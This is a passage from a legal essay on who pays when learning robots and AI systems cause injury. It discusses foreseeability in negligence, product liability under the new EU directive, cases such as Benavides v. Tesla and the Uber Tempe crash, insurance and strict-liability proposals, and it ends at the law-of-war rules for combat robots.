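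The jury also decides proximate cause, by asking whether the injury was of the same general nature as the risk that the defendant carelessly created. A claim can fail here if the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was too strange or the victim was outside the zone of danger. Courts have sometimes accepted strange chains of events. In one case that Abungu cites, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that his death was foreseeable, though the events were stranger than a pavement robot hitting a pedestrian on a pavement.

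### What the robot learned after it left the factory

The manufacturer could also argue that the robot's experience after sale was a superseding cause, a later event that frees a careless person from liability for harm he helped to bring about. The robot learned its shortcut over months of trips for the pharmacy, which the manufacturer did not arrange and could not watch. Scherer worries that courts could treat a learning machine's experience after sale this way. He points out that even the most careful designer cannot control or predict what a machine will encounter after it leaves the designer's hands.

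His worry is realistic, but the robot was sold on its ability to find unforeseen routes. The law professor Ryan Calo, whom Scherer quotes, wrote in 2015 that emergent behaviour, meaning useful behaviour that nobody could have predicted, is a "clearly stated goal of robotics and artificial intelligence". It would be strange for a court to treat the robot's learning as an outside event when the manufacturer had advertised it.

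The manufacturer's argument would be stronger if someone else had taught the robot the harmful behaviour. If teenagers blocked the pavement for fun for weeks, and the robot learned to use the cycle lane instead and knocked a cyclist off his bike, the manufacturer could blame the teenagers with some justice. But it was predictable that teenagers would interfere with a slow-moving machine in some such way, and foreseeable interference usually doesn't free the manufacturer from liability.

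In a 2004 article on learning machines, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold someone morally responsible for a machine only if that person can know how it will behave and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets both conditions, and so does an operator who follows the manual. When a machine keeps learning from its surroundings, the maker no longer knows what rules it will follow, and the operator cannot read them from its network. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Writers on war have since applied his idea to weapons, where the legal tests for blame are different.

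The argument's requirement of control is questionable. A man who lets a bad-tempered dog loose in a playground cannot control which child it bites, but we still blame him for letting it loose. Similarly, the manufacturer couldn't choose the robot's route that day, but it did choose to sell a robot that learns routes, for use on crowded pavements, without making it stop at alley mouths. If those choices were careless, the manufacturer can be blamed for the harm, and there is no responsibility gap.

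Matthias is right about the remaining cases, in which the manufacturer took every precaution that a reasonable company would take and the robot still hurt somebody. Nobody was at fault, so under negligence law the victim bears the loss. This also happens without robots, for example when a driver with no history of illness has a heart attack at the wheel. Learning machines may make it common, which is one reason some lawyers prefer liability without fault.

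### How broadly to describe the harm

Almost every step so far has depended on what exactly the manufacturer had to foresee. Here are four descriptions of the same accident.

| What the manufacturer had to foresee | Would a reasonable maker have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| The robot would learn this shortcut and hit a pedestrian at the end of the alley. | Almost certainly not. |
| The robot would take a route that nobody had tested and hit a pedestrian. | Yes, if the maker sells it as a machine that learns routes. |
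| The robot would hit a pedestrian. | Yes. |
| The robot would injure somebody in some way. | Yes, but this is also true of ladders and kettles. |

Defendants argue for something near the top of the table and claimants for something near the bottom. Most of the scholars Abungu discusses favour the claimants. Gabriel Weil would have courts hold AI developers liable if the general risk was foreseeable, even when the specific harm was not. Maarten Herbosch takes a similar view in a 2025 article on AI agents. According to Abungu's summary, he argues that a court can find negligence if a reasonable developer or user could foresee the category of harm. Herbosch therefore thinks negligence law needs a few refinements but no overhaul.

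This is a sensible reading of how courts treat other products. If a tyre bursts, the victim does not have to show that the maker foresaw which rivet on which road would burst it. But the idea of foreseeability does not determine how broad the category should be, so one judge might find an accident foreseeable while another finds it unforeseeable. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, whom Abungu also cites, say it is unclear how courts will decide whether harm from AI was unforeseeable.

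The main objection to the broadest description is that it makes developers liable for almost anything. Jack Balkin, a law professor quoted by Scherer, observed that some kind of injury is foreseeable whenever anyone introduces a new technology, although how and when it will happen may not be. If claimants only have to show that some kind of injury was foreseeable, every claimant will pass the test.

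Suppose a robot learns that its battery lasts longer if it waits beside the warm vent of a bakery. It blocks the vent, and the fumes poison the baker upstairs. A reasonable maker would have considered collisions, tripping and perhaps battery fires, but would probably not have thought of this. If the type of harm that must be foreseeable is defined as "collisions with people", the baker's claim fails, but if it is defined as "any injury from unexpected behaviour", he can establish foreseeability.

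Even then, to get compensation, he would still have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. So a broad description does much less damage than the objection suggests if the jury then looks seriously at breach. It would do more damage if jurors reasoned that selling any machine capable of surprising its maker is careless in itself. Every injury by a learning robot would then count as negligence, and the law would in effect impose strict liability under that name.

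### Is unpredictability the developer's own choice?

Abungu accepts the broad description but thinks other scholars leave out the reason for it. He argues that AI's unpredictability comes from "abstraction choices", a term he takes from work by Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar. Courts and writers, by contrast, often treat unpredictability as a natural feature of AI. An engineer who designs a coffee machine defines it by the water and beans that go in and the coffee that comes out, and leaves out where the beans come from. A developer who trains a large network also specifies what goes in and what should come out, and leaves the part in between to the training.

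The developer could have used written rules or a simple decision tree, which people can follow, but usually picks a neural network because it is more accurate. Autonomy is also the developer's choice. In reinforcement learning, a developer sets a reward and lets the system find its own way to earn it, knowing that nobody has specified what it should do in every situation. Abungu thinks it would be unfair for a developer to benefit from these choices and then use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

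He proposes keeping the law as it is wherever an injured person already has a fair chance of proving foreseeability. This includes states such as Oregon, and the questions of breach and proximate cause in every state, on which juries should keep weighing all the facts. He would change the duty stage in states that follow New York's approach. Judges there would accept that a personal injury is foreseeable if an autonomous agent causes it through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). In states that already presume a duty, only something extraordinary, such as a serious threat to national security, could defeat the presumption. The rule would cover only personal injury claims against developers.

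Under this proposal, the judge could not dismiss the New York pedestrian's case on the ground that nobody had expected the alley. She would get a jury hearing but would still have to pay experts to show that the manufacturer was careless. The proposal is therefore more modest than Abungu's talk of recalibrating the law suggests. This also protects it from the objection about unlimited liability, since the baker could get past the judge and still lose on proximate cause.

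Abungu rejects the defence that the whole industry uses these networks, because courts have long held that an industry's custom can itself be careless. He regards developers' spending on research into how networks work as a repair to a problem they created by putting performance first. He is less convincing on whether they had an alternative. A decision tree is a realistic choice for scoring loan applications, but probably nobody can write one that steers a robot through a crowd using camera images. The delivery robot's manufacturer therefore had to choose between using a network and not building the robot. It is still responsible for that choice, but a jury could reasonably find that it chose well.

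The torts scholars Esper and Keating argue that negligence liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make anyone more careful, because people cannot take precautions against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu finds this persuasive but incomplete. He replies that his rule might encourage developers to use more transparent models, and that helping injured people get legal protection is worthwhile anyway. However, negligence is a roundabout way to provide that protection.

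### Those who could find out have little reason to look

Abungu asks whether developers should answer for harm they could not predict, while Rane looks at how much they could have predicted if they had tried. Ordinary people are bad at foreseeing what AI systems will do, because they expect humanlike behaviour from anything that seems humanlike. Developers could foresee much more if they spent time and money on it, but they have the least incentive to do so. Rane calls this the foreseeability paradox.

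One of Rane's examples is an image classifier that was very good at labelling wolves. Researchers found that it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs in its training data. A customer who saw it label a hundred wolves correctly would have no reason to suspect a problem, but its developers could have found it by examining which parts of each picture affected the answer.

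If the delivery robot's manufacturer tests thoroughly and finds that its robots sometimes take alleys too fast, the pedestrian's lawyer can use the test report to prove that the company foresaw the danger. If the company never runs the tests, there is no report. Negligence law partly addresses this, because the standard is what a reasonable company would have known, and a reasonable company tests its products. But the pedestrian then has to prove what the missing tests would have found, probably without access to the software.

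Rane would reverse the burden of proof. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it where its decisions carry a significant risk of harming people. A developer could rebut them with evidence such as published studies of the system's behavior, independent tests on realistic uses, and data that others can check. Rane compares this with *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), the rule under which a defendant who controlled whatever caused an injury may have to explain it.

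This is the best answer to the problem of the unwritten report, because a manufacturer that had not tested its robot would have no evidence to give the court. But the presumption against harmful uses would apply to every pavement robot and self-driving car until its maker rebutted it, so it would work rather like a licence that courts grant after an accident. Small manufacturers might not be able to afford the studies. Rane also overstates developers' secrecy by claiming that the makers of the main closed systems publish no behavioural tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish system cards that report such tests, although outsiders cannot always check them.

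### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Rane notes, citing a news report of the federal investigation, that the software did not recognise that a pedestrian might be jaywalking. This was a foreseeable design failure, since people cross roads away from crossings every day.

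No court ruled on Uber's negligence, because the company settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2019 prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged the safety driver with negligent homicide the following year, after police concluded she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

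Before the crash, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this kind of outcome. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system and its makers.

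The Tempe crash fits her description only in part. The driver could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, which was her one task. But people are known to be bad at monitoring a machine for hours when it rarely needs help, and Uber had given her that job. The federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its safety drivers as a contributing factor, but only she faced a criminal charge. In the invented case, the likely crumple zone is the pharmacy's clerk, who could have stopped the robot from a screen.

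Rane cites an experiment on human-robot teams in which participants held the robot more responsible, and its human teammate less responsible, when the robot behaved unexpectedly. This tendency may influence juries more than prosecutors, because prosecutors cannot charge a robot.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that steers, brakes and accelerates but needs an attentive driver. He told the police, "I dropped my phone, and looked down," according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). The car went through a T-junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

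Their lawyers relied mainly on product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Quimbee, which publishes case summaries, lists three alleged design defects. A driver who had taken his hands off the wheel for too long could reactivate Autopilot at once by shifting into park and back into drive. Drivers could switch Autopilot on wherever there were lane markings, although Tesla had designed it for divided highways with limited access. Autopilot also failed to warn McGee or brake for the obstacles ahead. According to the defence law firm WSHB, a claim of negligent misrepresentation failed before trial because Tesla owed the victims no direct duty that could support it. A claim can therefore fail for lack of a duty even when the product's maker is an obvious defendant.

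Foreseeability also mattered in the product claims, but there Tesla had to foresee a person's behaviour. Under one of Florida's tests, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Drivers often get distracted, and a system that does most of the driving gives them more opportunity to do so.

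Tesla's better argument was about causation. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the speed of 45 miles an hour he had set (CleanTechnica, 2025). If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, he might have looked for his phone anyway, but he might also have kept his eyes on the road if he hadn't thought the car was driving itself. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to the German broadcaster DW, this made Tesla liable for $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

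Juries have not always decided this way. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* contrasts the case with the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The jury in that trial cleared Tesla, and the driver had been drinking. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had done nothing wrong.

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported that Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in July on Tesla's side, argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that a manufacturer does not insure people against every injury its product causes. It warns that braking for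 hazards outside the lane could make cars stop suddenly and needlessly in front of other traffic. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. The Chamber is an advocate, but its point about 2019 cars is serious because Florida judges a design by the technology of its time. It is less persuasive about restricting Autopilot to the highways Tesla had designed it for, since that was largely a matter of deciding where the system should switch on. If the appeal court accepts that a maker need not guard against an operator's obvious carelessness, the delivery robot's manufacturer will have a new defence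 based on the clerk's failure to watch the screen.

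## Does liability without fault solve the problem?

Liability without fault solves part of the problem. An injured pedestrian no longer has to prove that anybody was careless, which is often the hardest thing to prove about a learning robot. But most strict liability rules require her to prove something else, such as a defect in the robot, and courts decide what counts as a defect partly by asking what people could have expected or discovered. What was foreseeable therefore still matters, though it usually harms her claim less than it would in negligence.

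### Activities that stay dangerous

In most American states, a contractor who cracks a neighbour's wall with explosives has to pay for the damage, however careful he was. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of case law many courts follow, sets two conditions for this kind of strict liability in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

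The delivery robot would probably fail the test. It was foreseeable that it might hit somebody, but a machine moving at walking pace is far less dangerous than dynamite. The argument for liability without fault also gets weaker as the robots become more common. Cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, but nearly everybody uses them, so courts judge drivers by negligence. The commander's armed drone would easily pass the test, though armed forces usually have immunity from civil claims over combat.

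In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway car. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because proper care prevents such leaks, and negligence law already holds careless people liable. He thought strict liability suits activities that remain dangerous despite care, where the only other precaution is to do less of them or move them elsewhere. On this reasoning, if a robot maker defeats a negligence claim by proving that no amount of care would have prevented the accident, that proof is also the best argument for holding it strictly liable. The pedestrian would still have to persuade the court that the risk was highly significant.

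Russian law is more generous to the injured person. Under Article 1079 of the Civil Code, anyone whose activity involves a "source of increased danger" must pay for the harm it causes, whether or not they were at fault. The article's examples include vehicles, machinery, high-voltage electricity and explosives, but other activities can also qualify. In 2010 Russia's Supreme Court told lower courts to look for activities that are more likely to cause harm because people cannot fully control them, which almost exactly describes using a robot that picks its own routes.

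Whoever lawfully possesses the source normally pays, so the pedestrian would sue the pharmacy. She would have to prove her injury and that the robot caused it, but not that the robot had a defect. The pharmacy could avoid liability by proving that an extraordinary natural event or the pedestrian's own intent caused the harm, and a court could reduce her compensation if she had been grossly careless. If a thief had taken over the robot, the thief would pay instead, unless the pharmacy had carelessly made the theft possible. Her main difficulty would be persuading a judge that a slow parcel robot belongs in the same category as a lorry.

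### Defective products

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay when a defect in its product injures someone. The two main kinds of defect are manufacturing defects and design defects. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked wheel, and the maker is liable even if its quality control was excellent. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every copy has it. The delivery robot had no broken part and was learning as its maker had intended, so the pedestrian has to argue that the design was defective.

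Under the American Law Institute's version of the rule, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's *foreseeable* risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The pedestrian would propose the compulsory stop at alley mouths, and the jury would compare its cost with the injuries it would prevent, which is nearly the same inquiry as in negligence. The rule helps her because she can also sue the shop that sold the robot and need not show who at the maker made a mistake, but the maker can still argue about what it should have foreseen.

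Some courts have found a way round this. In *Phillips v. Kimwood Machine* (1974), a sanding machine threw a sheet of fibreboard back at the worker feeding it. Oregon's Supreme Court told judges to assume that the seller had known of the danger, then ask whether a reasonable seller would still have sold the machine as it was. Under this test, the maker of the delivery robot cannot argue in its defence that nobody foresaw the alley. The baker poisoned by fumes when a robot blocked his vent would also have a fair chance of winning, although no engineer would have thought of such an accident. The test is probably the cleanest way to take foresight out of a design case, but it exposes makers to claims over dangers that nobody could have known about, and few American courts now use it in its pure form.

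### What the new European directive changes

The European Union has had strict product liability since 1985. Directive 2024/2853, set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), replaced the old law. Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product, however the customer obtains it. This mainly affects any separate firm that wrote the robot's navigation software, since the robot itself was always a product. The pedestrian can sue both companies for the full amount, and the companies then divide it between themselves. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a manufacturer that builds it into a robot is liable for its defects.

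Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide courts but do not create separate rules, go further. According to recital 32, a company that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

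Recital 32 supports the pedestrian but does not settle her case, because Article 7 makes learning only one factor among several and she must still prove a defect. Suppose delivery robots injure three people per million trips while couriers on bicycles injure ten. The maker would argue that the public cannot be entitled to more safety than this. She would reply that a sensible courier slows down when leaving an alley. The directive does not settle whether a court should compare the fleet's overall record or the single manoeuvre. Her comparison fits the text better, since a good average does not excuse a hazard that a simple speed limit would have removed. A court might side with the maker if no single change could have prevented the robot's error.

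The manufacturer can more easily blame the robot's later experience under the 1985 law than under the new one. Under the new law, it can still escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless software within its control caused the defect (Article 11). Being able to send the robot updates is enough for control, and recital 50 specifically mentions machine-learning algorithms. Selling robots that it cannot update would be a poor way to avoid liability, because the pedestrian could argue that the defect was the lack of any limit on what the robot could learn, which existed on the day of the sale.

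The clerk's failure to watch the screen doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the pedestrian either. Under Article 13, only the pedestrian's own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for, can reduce it. Recital 31 also treats a machine operator's lapses of concentration as foreseeable behaviour, so a European court would be less receptive than an American one to the defence that a careless user was to blame.

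### Proof when nobody can explain the robot

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. Article 10 then requires courts to presume some of what she cannot prove.

| What the pedestrian shows | What the court presumes | How it might arise |
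|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence as required. | The robot was defective. | It refuses to hand over the robot's route records. |
| The robot broke a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. | The robot was defective. | It could not record its operation, although the law required that. |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury. | The robot was defective. | It spun on the spot and struck her. |
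| The robot was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of injury. | The defect caused the injury. | It had no speed limit at alley mouths and hit her at one. |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely. | The defect, the causal link or both. | Nobody can explain why its network chose the alley. |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for learned software. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and the pedestrian does not have to explain how the system works to show that explaining it would be too hard. She must still show that a defect is *likely*, so the presumption lowers the standard of proof without reversing the burden entirely. A court could find a defect likely because the robot came out of an alley at full speed, and the manufacturer would then have to show that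 something else caused the accident.

Disclosure rules also partly address the problem of a company that avoids testing so that it has no incriminating report. A court can use them to make the company compile and sort data it already has, but not to make it run the missing tests.

In October 2026 the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, proposed a different solution (Mondaq, *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, 2026). In cases that are exceptionally hard to prove, the manufacturer would choose between accepting the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, and trying to rebut a presumption of defect. If a claim is worth £100,000 and a defence would cost £20,000, a manufacturer that accepts the defect pays £50,000. If it fights with a probability q of winning, it expects to pay £20,000 + (1 − q) × £100,000, which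 is less than £50,000 only if q is above 70%. The manufacturer would therefore fight only when it had strong evidence, and injured people would more often get something quickly. But a person with a very good claim might receive half of what she deserved, unless the court adjusted the figure.

### The defence that nobody could have known

Article 11 is the provision that most openly makes liability depend on foresight again. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company itself knew. If the manufacturer keeps control of the robot through updates, knowledge gained during that period also counts, so a discovery made two years after the sale may defeat the defence.

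The robot's maker would argue that no test could have revealed what the robot would learn months later. A 2001 English decision under the older law, *A v National Blood Authority*, suggests why this defence may fail. More than a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from transfused blood. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. The judge held that producers could not use the defence once the risk was known, even if they could not identify a particular infected bag. By the same reasoning, the robot's maker should not be able to use the defence, because everybody knows that learning robots may pick up dangerous habits, even if nobody could have predicted this one.

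The answer again depends on how the court describes the defect. An engineer could have quickly discovered that the robot "had no limit on the speed at which it left untested alleys", but perhaps nobody could have discovered that "its network gave too much weight to journey time when parcels were urgent and the light was low". The first description is more sensible because it identifies what the maker could have changed, but a court need not adopt it. Countries may also abolish the defence for particular kinds of product if this is justified in the public interest. *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a survey by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, notes that Hungary has limited the defence for medicines. A country that wanted certainty about learning robots could do the same for them.

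### From paper to courtrooms

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A robot sold earlier stays under the 1985 directive, and the Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two systems will run side by side for about ten years.

A directive requires governments to change their own laws, and many were slow to do so. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished, while 13 of the 27 countries, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October and went beyond the directive by letting courts order third parties, including suppliers, software firms and product safety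 authorities, to disclose evidence. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had still not published a draft, although the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline, which had not changed.

Delay matters because a private person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. If her country is late in adopting the directive, the pedestrian can ask the court to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible, or she can try to sue the state for the delay. Neither option is attractive to an injured person. The rules may also differ between countries, even though the directive bans stricter or looser national versions. Finland and Sweden, for example, have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for when proof is too difficult.

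### The directive that the Commission withdrew

Under the Product Liability Directive the pedestrian can sue the robot's makers, but usually not the business that uses it. To make the pharmacy pay because nobody was watching the screen, she has to rely on her country's ordinary law, which often requires fault. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with such claims.

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, capped at €2 million for death or injury. The Commission's 2022 proposal instead kept the requirement of fault. If a claimant proved that the user of an AI system had broken a relevant duty of care, courts would in many cases have presumed that the breach caused what the system did. They could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its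 effort to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

The subject came back in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for a new liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which everybody would call junk and blame on its maker. The comparison is good politics, but an exploding charger is plainly defective and a robot that takes a short cut may not be. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. That reply is weak on liability, because the Act regulates how companies build and sell systems and does not give an injured person a claim for damages.

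Supporters also want liability to cover harm during development. The interview programme *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) traces this concern to recent incidents involving AI agents. The same problem arises with robots, because a company that hurts a passer-by while testing a prototype on a pavement could argue that it had not yet put the machine on the market or into service, which is a complete defence under the Product Liability Directive.

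Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer. An Italian pedestrian would therefore have some of the help that the abandoned directive would have offered throughout the EU.

### Certificates in exchange for lighter liability

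Scherer wanted to use liability to push companies towards safety checks. He proposed that a new American agency certify AI systems. Uncertified systems would remain legal, but everyone who made, sold or operated one would be strictly liable for the harm it caused. The makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability, and an injured person would have to prove negligence.

Each company could decide whether certification was worth the trouble. A university spin-off with ten robots might accept strict liability, while a firm with 10,000 would probably pay for the tests. The scheme also gives makers a financial reason to examine their products, because those that refuse must pay for all the harm their products cause.

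It is hard to decide what a certificate can honestly certify. If 50 delivery robots each made 20 trips a day for a month without a collision, that would show with 95% confidence that they hit somebody on fewer than one trip in 10,000. The same fleet would have to run for about 82 years without a death to show that they kill somebody on fewer than one trip in ten million. A certificate based on trials would therefore provide very little evidence about rare disasters, and it would soon be out of date for a robot that learns after sale.

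The agency could instead certify fixed limits, such as a top speed and a list of approved streets, and require a new certificate when a robot's behaviour changes substantially. But companies have got round other approval procedures. Voeneky and Schmidt (2022), in *Fostering the Common Good*, cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX and the diesel emissions scandal as examples. They propose that makers of high-risk AI products pay money into a fund before sale, in proportion to a risk that independent experts would assess, much as banks must hold capital.

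A more serious objection is that Scherer's bargain lightens liability for accidents in which victims cannot prove negligence, because the accidents that remain after careful certification are largely ones that nobody anticipated. If the agency certified the pharmacy's robot and missed the problem with alleys, the pedestrian might get nothing, whereas she would win against the maker of a robot that nobody had checked. Certification would be fairer if it reduced insurance premiums or fines and left her claim intact. EU countries would have to preserve such claims for products, because the directive bars them from weakening an injured person's rights against a manufacturer.

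### Making the robot pay

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons", which would make them responsible for repairing the damage they cause. There is a precedent in companies, which are not human either but can own property, sign contracts and be held liable in court. A single defendant would be convenient when a robot's hardware, software, training data and daily supervision come from four different businesses.

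A company can pay damages because people have put money into it. A robot owns nothing, so an injured person would receive only the money somebody had set aside for the robot. Compulsory insurance provides that money without making the robot a legal person. Legal personhood might also protect the people who profit from the robot. A manufacturer could give each machine a few thousand euros, let it be sued, and avoid paying the rest of the damages for a broken hip when the machine went bankrupt.

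More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in a 2018 open letter, arguing that the proposal overestimated what robots could do and that existing models of legal personality did not fit them. An expert group that advised the Commission concluded in 2019 that robots did not need legal personality, since the harm they cause can generally be traced to existing persons or companies. The Parliament itself took that view in its 2020 resolution. This position is convincing for compensation. Lawyers are troubled by cases in which nobody was at fault, and in those cases the law has to decide which human or company should pay anyway.

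### Let the insurer pay first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the people who are hurt, including the person in the driver's seat. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An injured cyclist has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but does not have to prove that anybody was careless or that the software was defective.

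However, the insurer need not pay the person in charge of the car if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting it drive itself when that was not appropriate. The policy can also exclude an owner's injuries if the owner tampered with the software or failed to install updates that they knew, or ought to have known, were critical to safety. The rules have had little practical use so far because they depend on government approval of self-driving cars, and the government planned to complete the approval system, under a separate 2024 Act, only in the second half of 2027.

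The arrangement moves the argument about unpredictable software to two companies that can afford it. An insurer with thousands of similar claims may notice a pattern that one injured person would never see, and it can raise the premium for a model that crashes too often even if it doesn't know why. But the insurer must still prove a defect or fault to recover its money. If it usually can't, car owners will pay through their premiums for faults that only the manufacturer could have corrected. The pharmacy's robot is very unlikely to count as a self-driving car under this scheme, but a city could demand similar insurance before allowing such robots on its pavements. Any such system works only for losses that insurers can cover, which excludes the worst catastrophes.

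### The case against strict liability

Critics usually object that strict liability discourages useful inventions. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the law professor Ryan Abbott argued that once a machine is safer than the person it replaces, courts should judge it by negligence, because strict liability would slow the adoption of machines that prevent accidents.

To illustrate his concern, suppose robots injure two people per million deliveries, human couriers injure five, and each injury costs $100,000. The couriers are careless in only two of their five accidents, so their employers pay $200,000 per million deliveries. A strictly liable robot firm also pays $200,000. The law then gives the firm no advantage for preventing three injuries out of five, and if robots cost slightly more to run, pharmacies will keep using people.

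The objection is sound, but it applies to treating the two methods differently. If couriers' employers also paid for all five injuries, their bill would be $500,000 and robots would have the advantage they deserve. Employers already pay for their workers' careless mistakes without being careless themselves, so making them pay for injuries that involve no carelessness is a smaller step than it may seem. It is politically harder, however, and until lawmakers take it, Abbott has a reasonable case wherever a machine has clearly proved safer than people.

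Strict liability can also influence conduct that negligence law leaves alone. Esper and Keating are right that nobody can take particular precautions against an accident they cannot anticipate, but the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability affects *how much* of an activity people carry out. Suppose each robot earns its owner $60 a year and causes an average of $70 of harm a year despite every reasonable precaution. Under negligence law, a careful owner pays for none of the harm and keeps the robot. Under strict liability, he loses $10 a year and withdraws it, at least from the busiest streets. To make that decision, he needs to know only what the robots cost him in total, which he will learn after a few years.

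Strict liability is also unfair to other victims. Suppose a delivery robot breaks one pedestrian's hip, and a cyclist whose tyre burst through nobody's fault causes the same injury to another. The first pedestrian gets compensation and the second gets nothing. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) gives two reasons for Britain's original no-fault regime. Manufacturers can absorb losses through insurance or slightly higher prices, and injured people find it difficult to prove what went wrong. Both reasons apply more strongly to the robot's maker than to the cyclist, which explains why the law treats the defendants differently, but this is little comfort to the second pedestrian.

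New Zealand would treat both pedestrians alike, whether or not anyone could have predicted the robot's route. Since 1974 a public scheme there has paid for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return injured people mostly cannot sue for compensation. But a manufacturer whose robots keep hitting people does not pay for each injury, so a regulator has to notice the problem and stop it.

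## When is it unlawful to use a combat robot whose behaviour is uncertain?

Using a combat robot whose behaviour is uncertain is unlawful when the person who activates it cannot reasonably expect it to attack military targets and keep civilian harm within legal limits. The law of war does not require certainty that a weapon will work, and it sets no maximum error rate. Whether the expectation is reasonable depends on how often the robot makes mistakes, how many civilians and civilian objects it will come across, and what the commander knew about both. These rules are the farmer's main protection, because his family probably could not sue for damages over harm caused in combat.

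### The rules in the treaty

The main text is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. A gunner who fires over a hill without knowing what is on the other side breaks the rule even if his gun is accurate. The ban also covers disproportionate attacks, in which the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage.

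Article 57 requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Attackers must warn civilians in advance if circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of military as well as humanitarian needs.

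Article 36 requires a weapon review whenever a state develops or acquires a new weapon.

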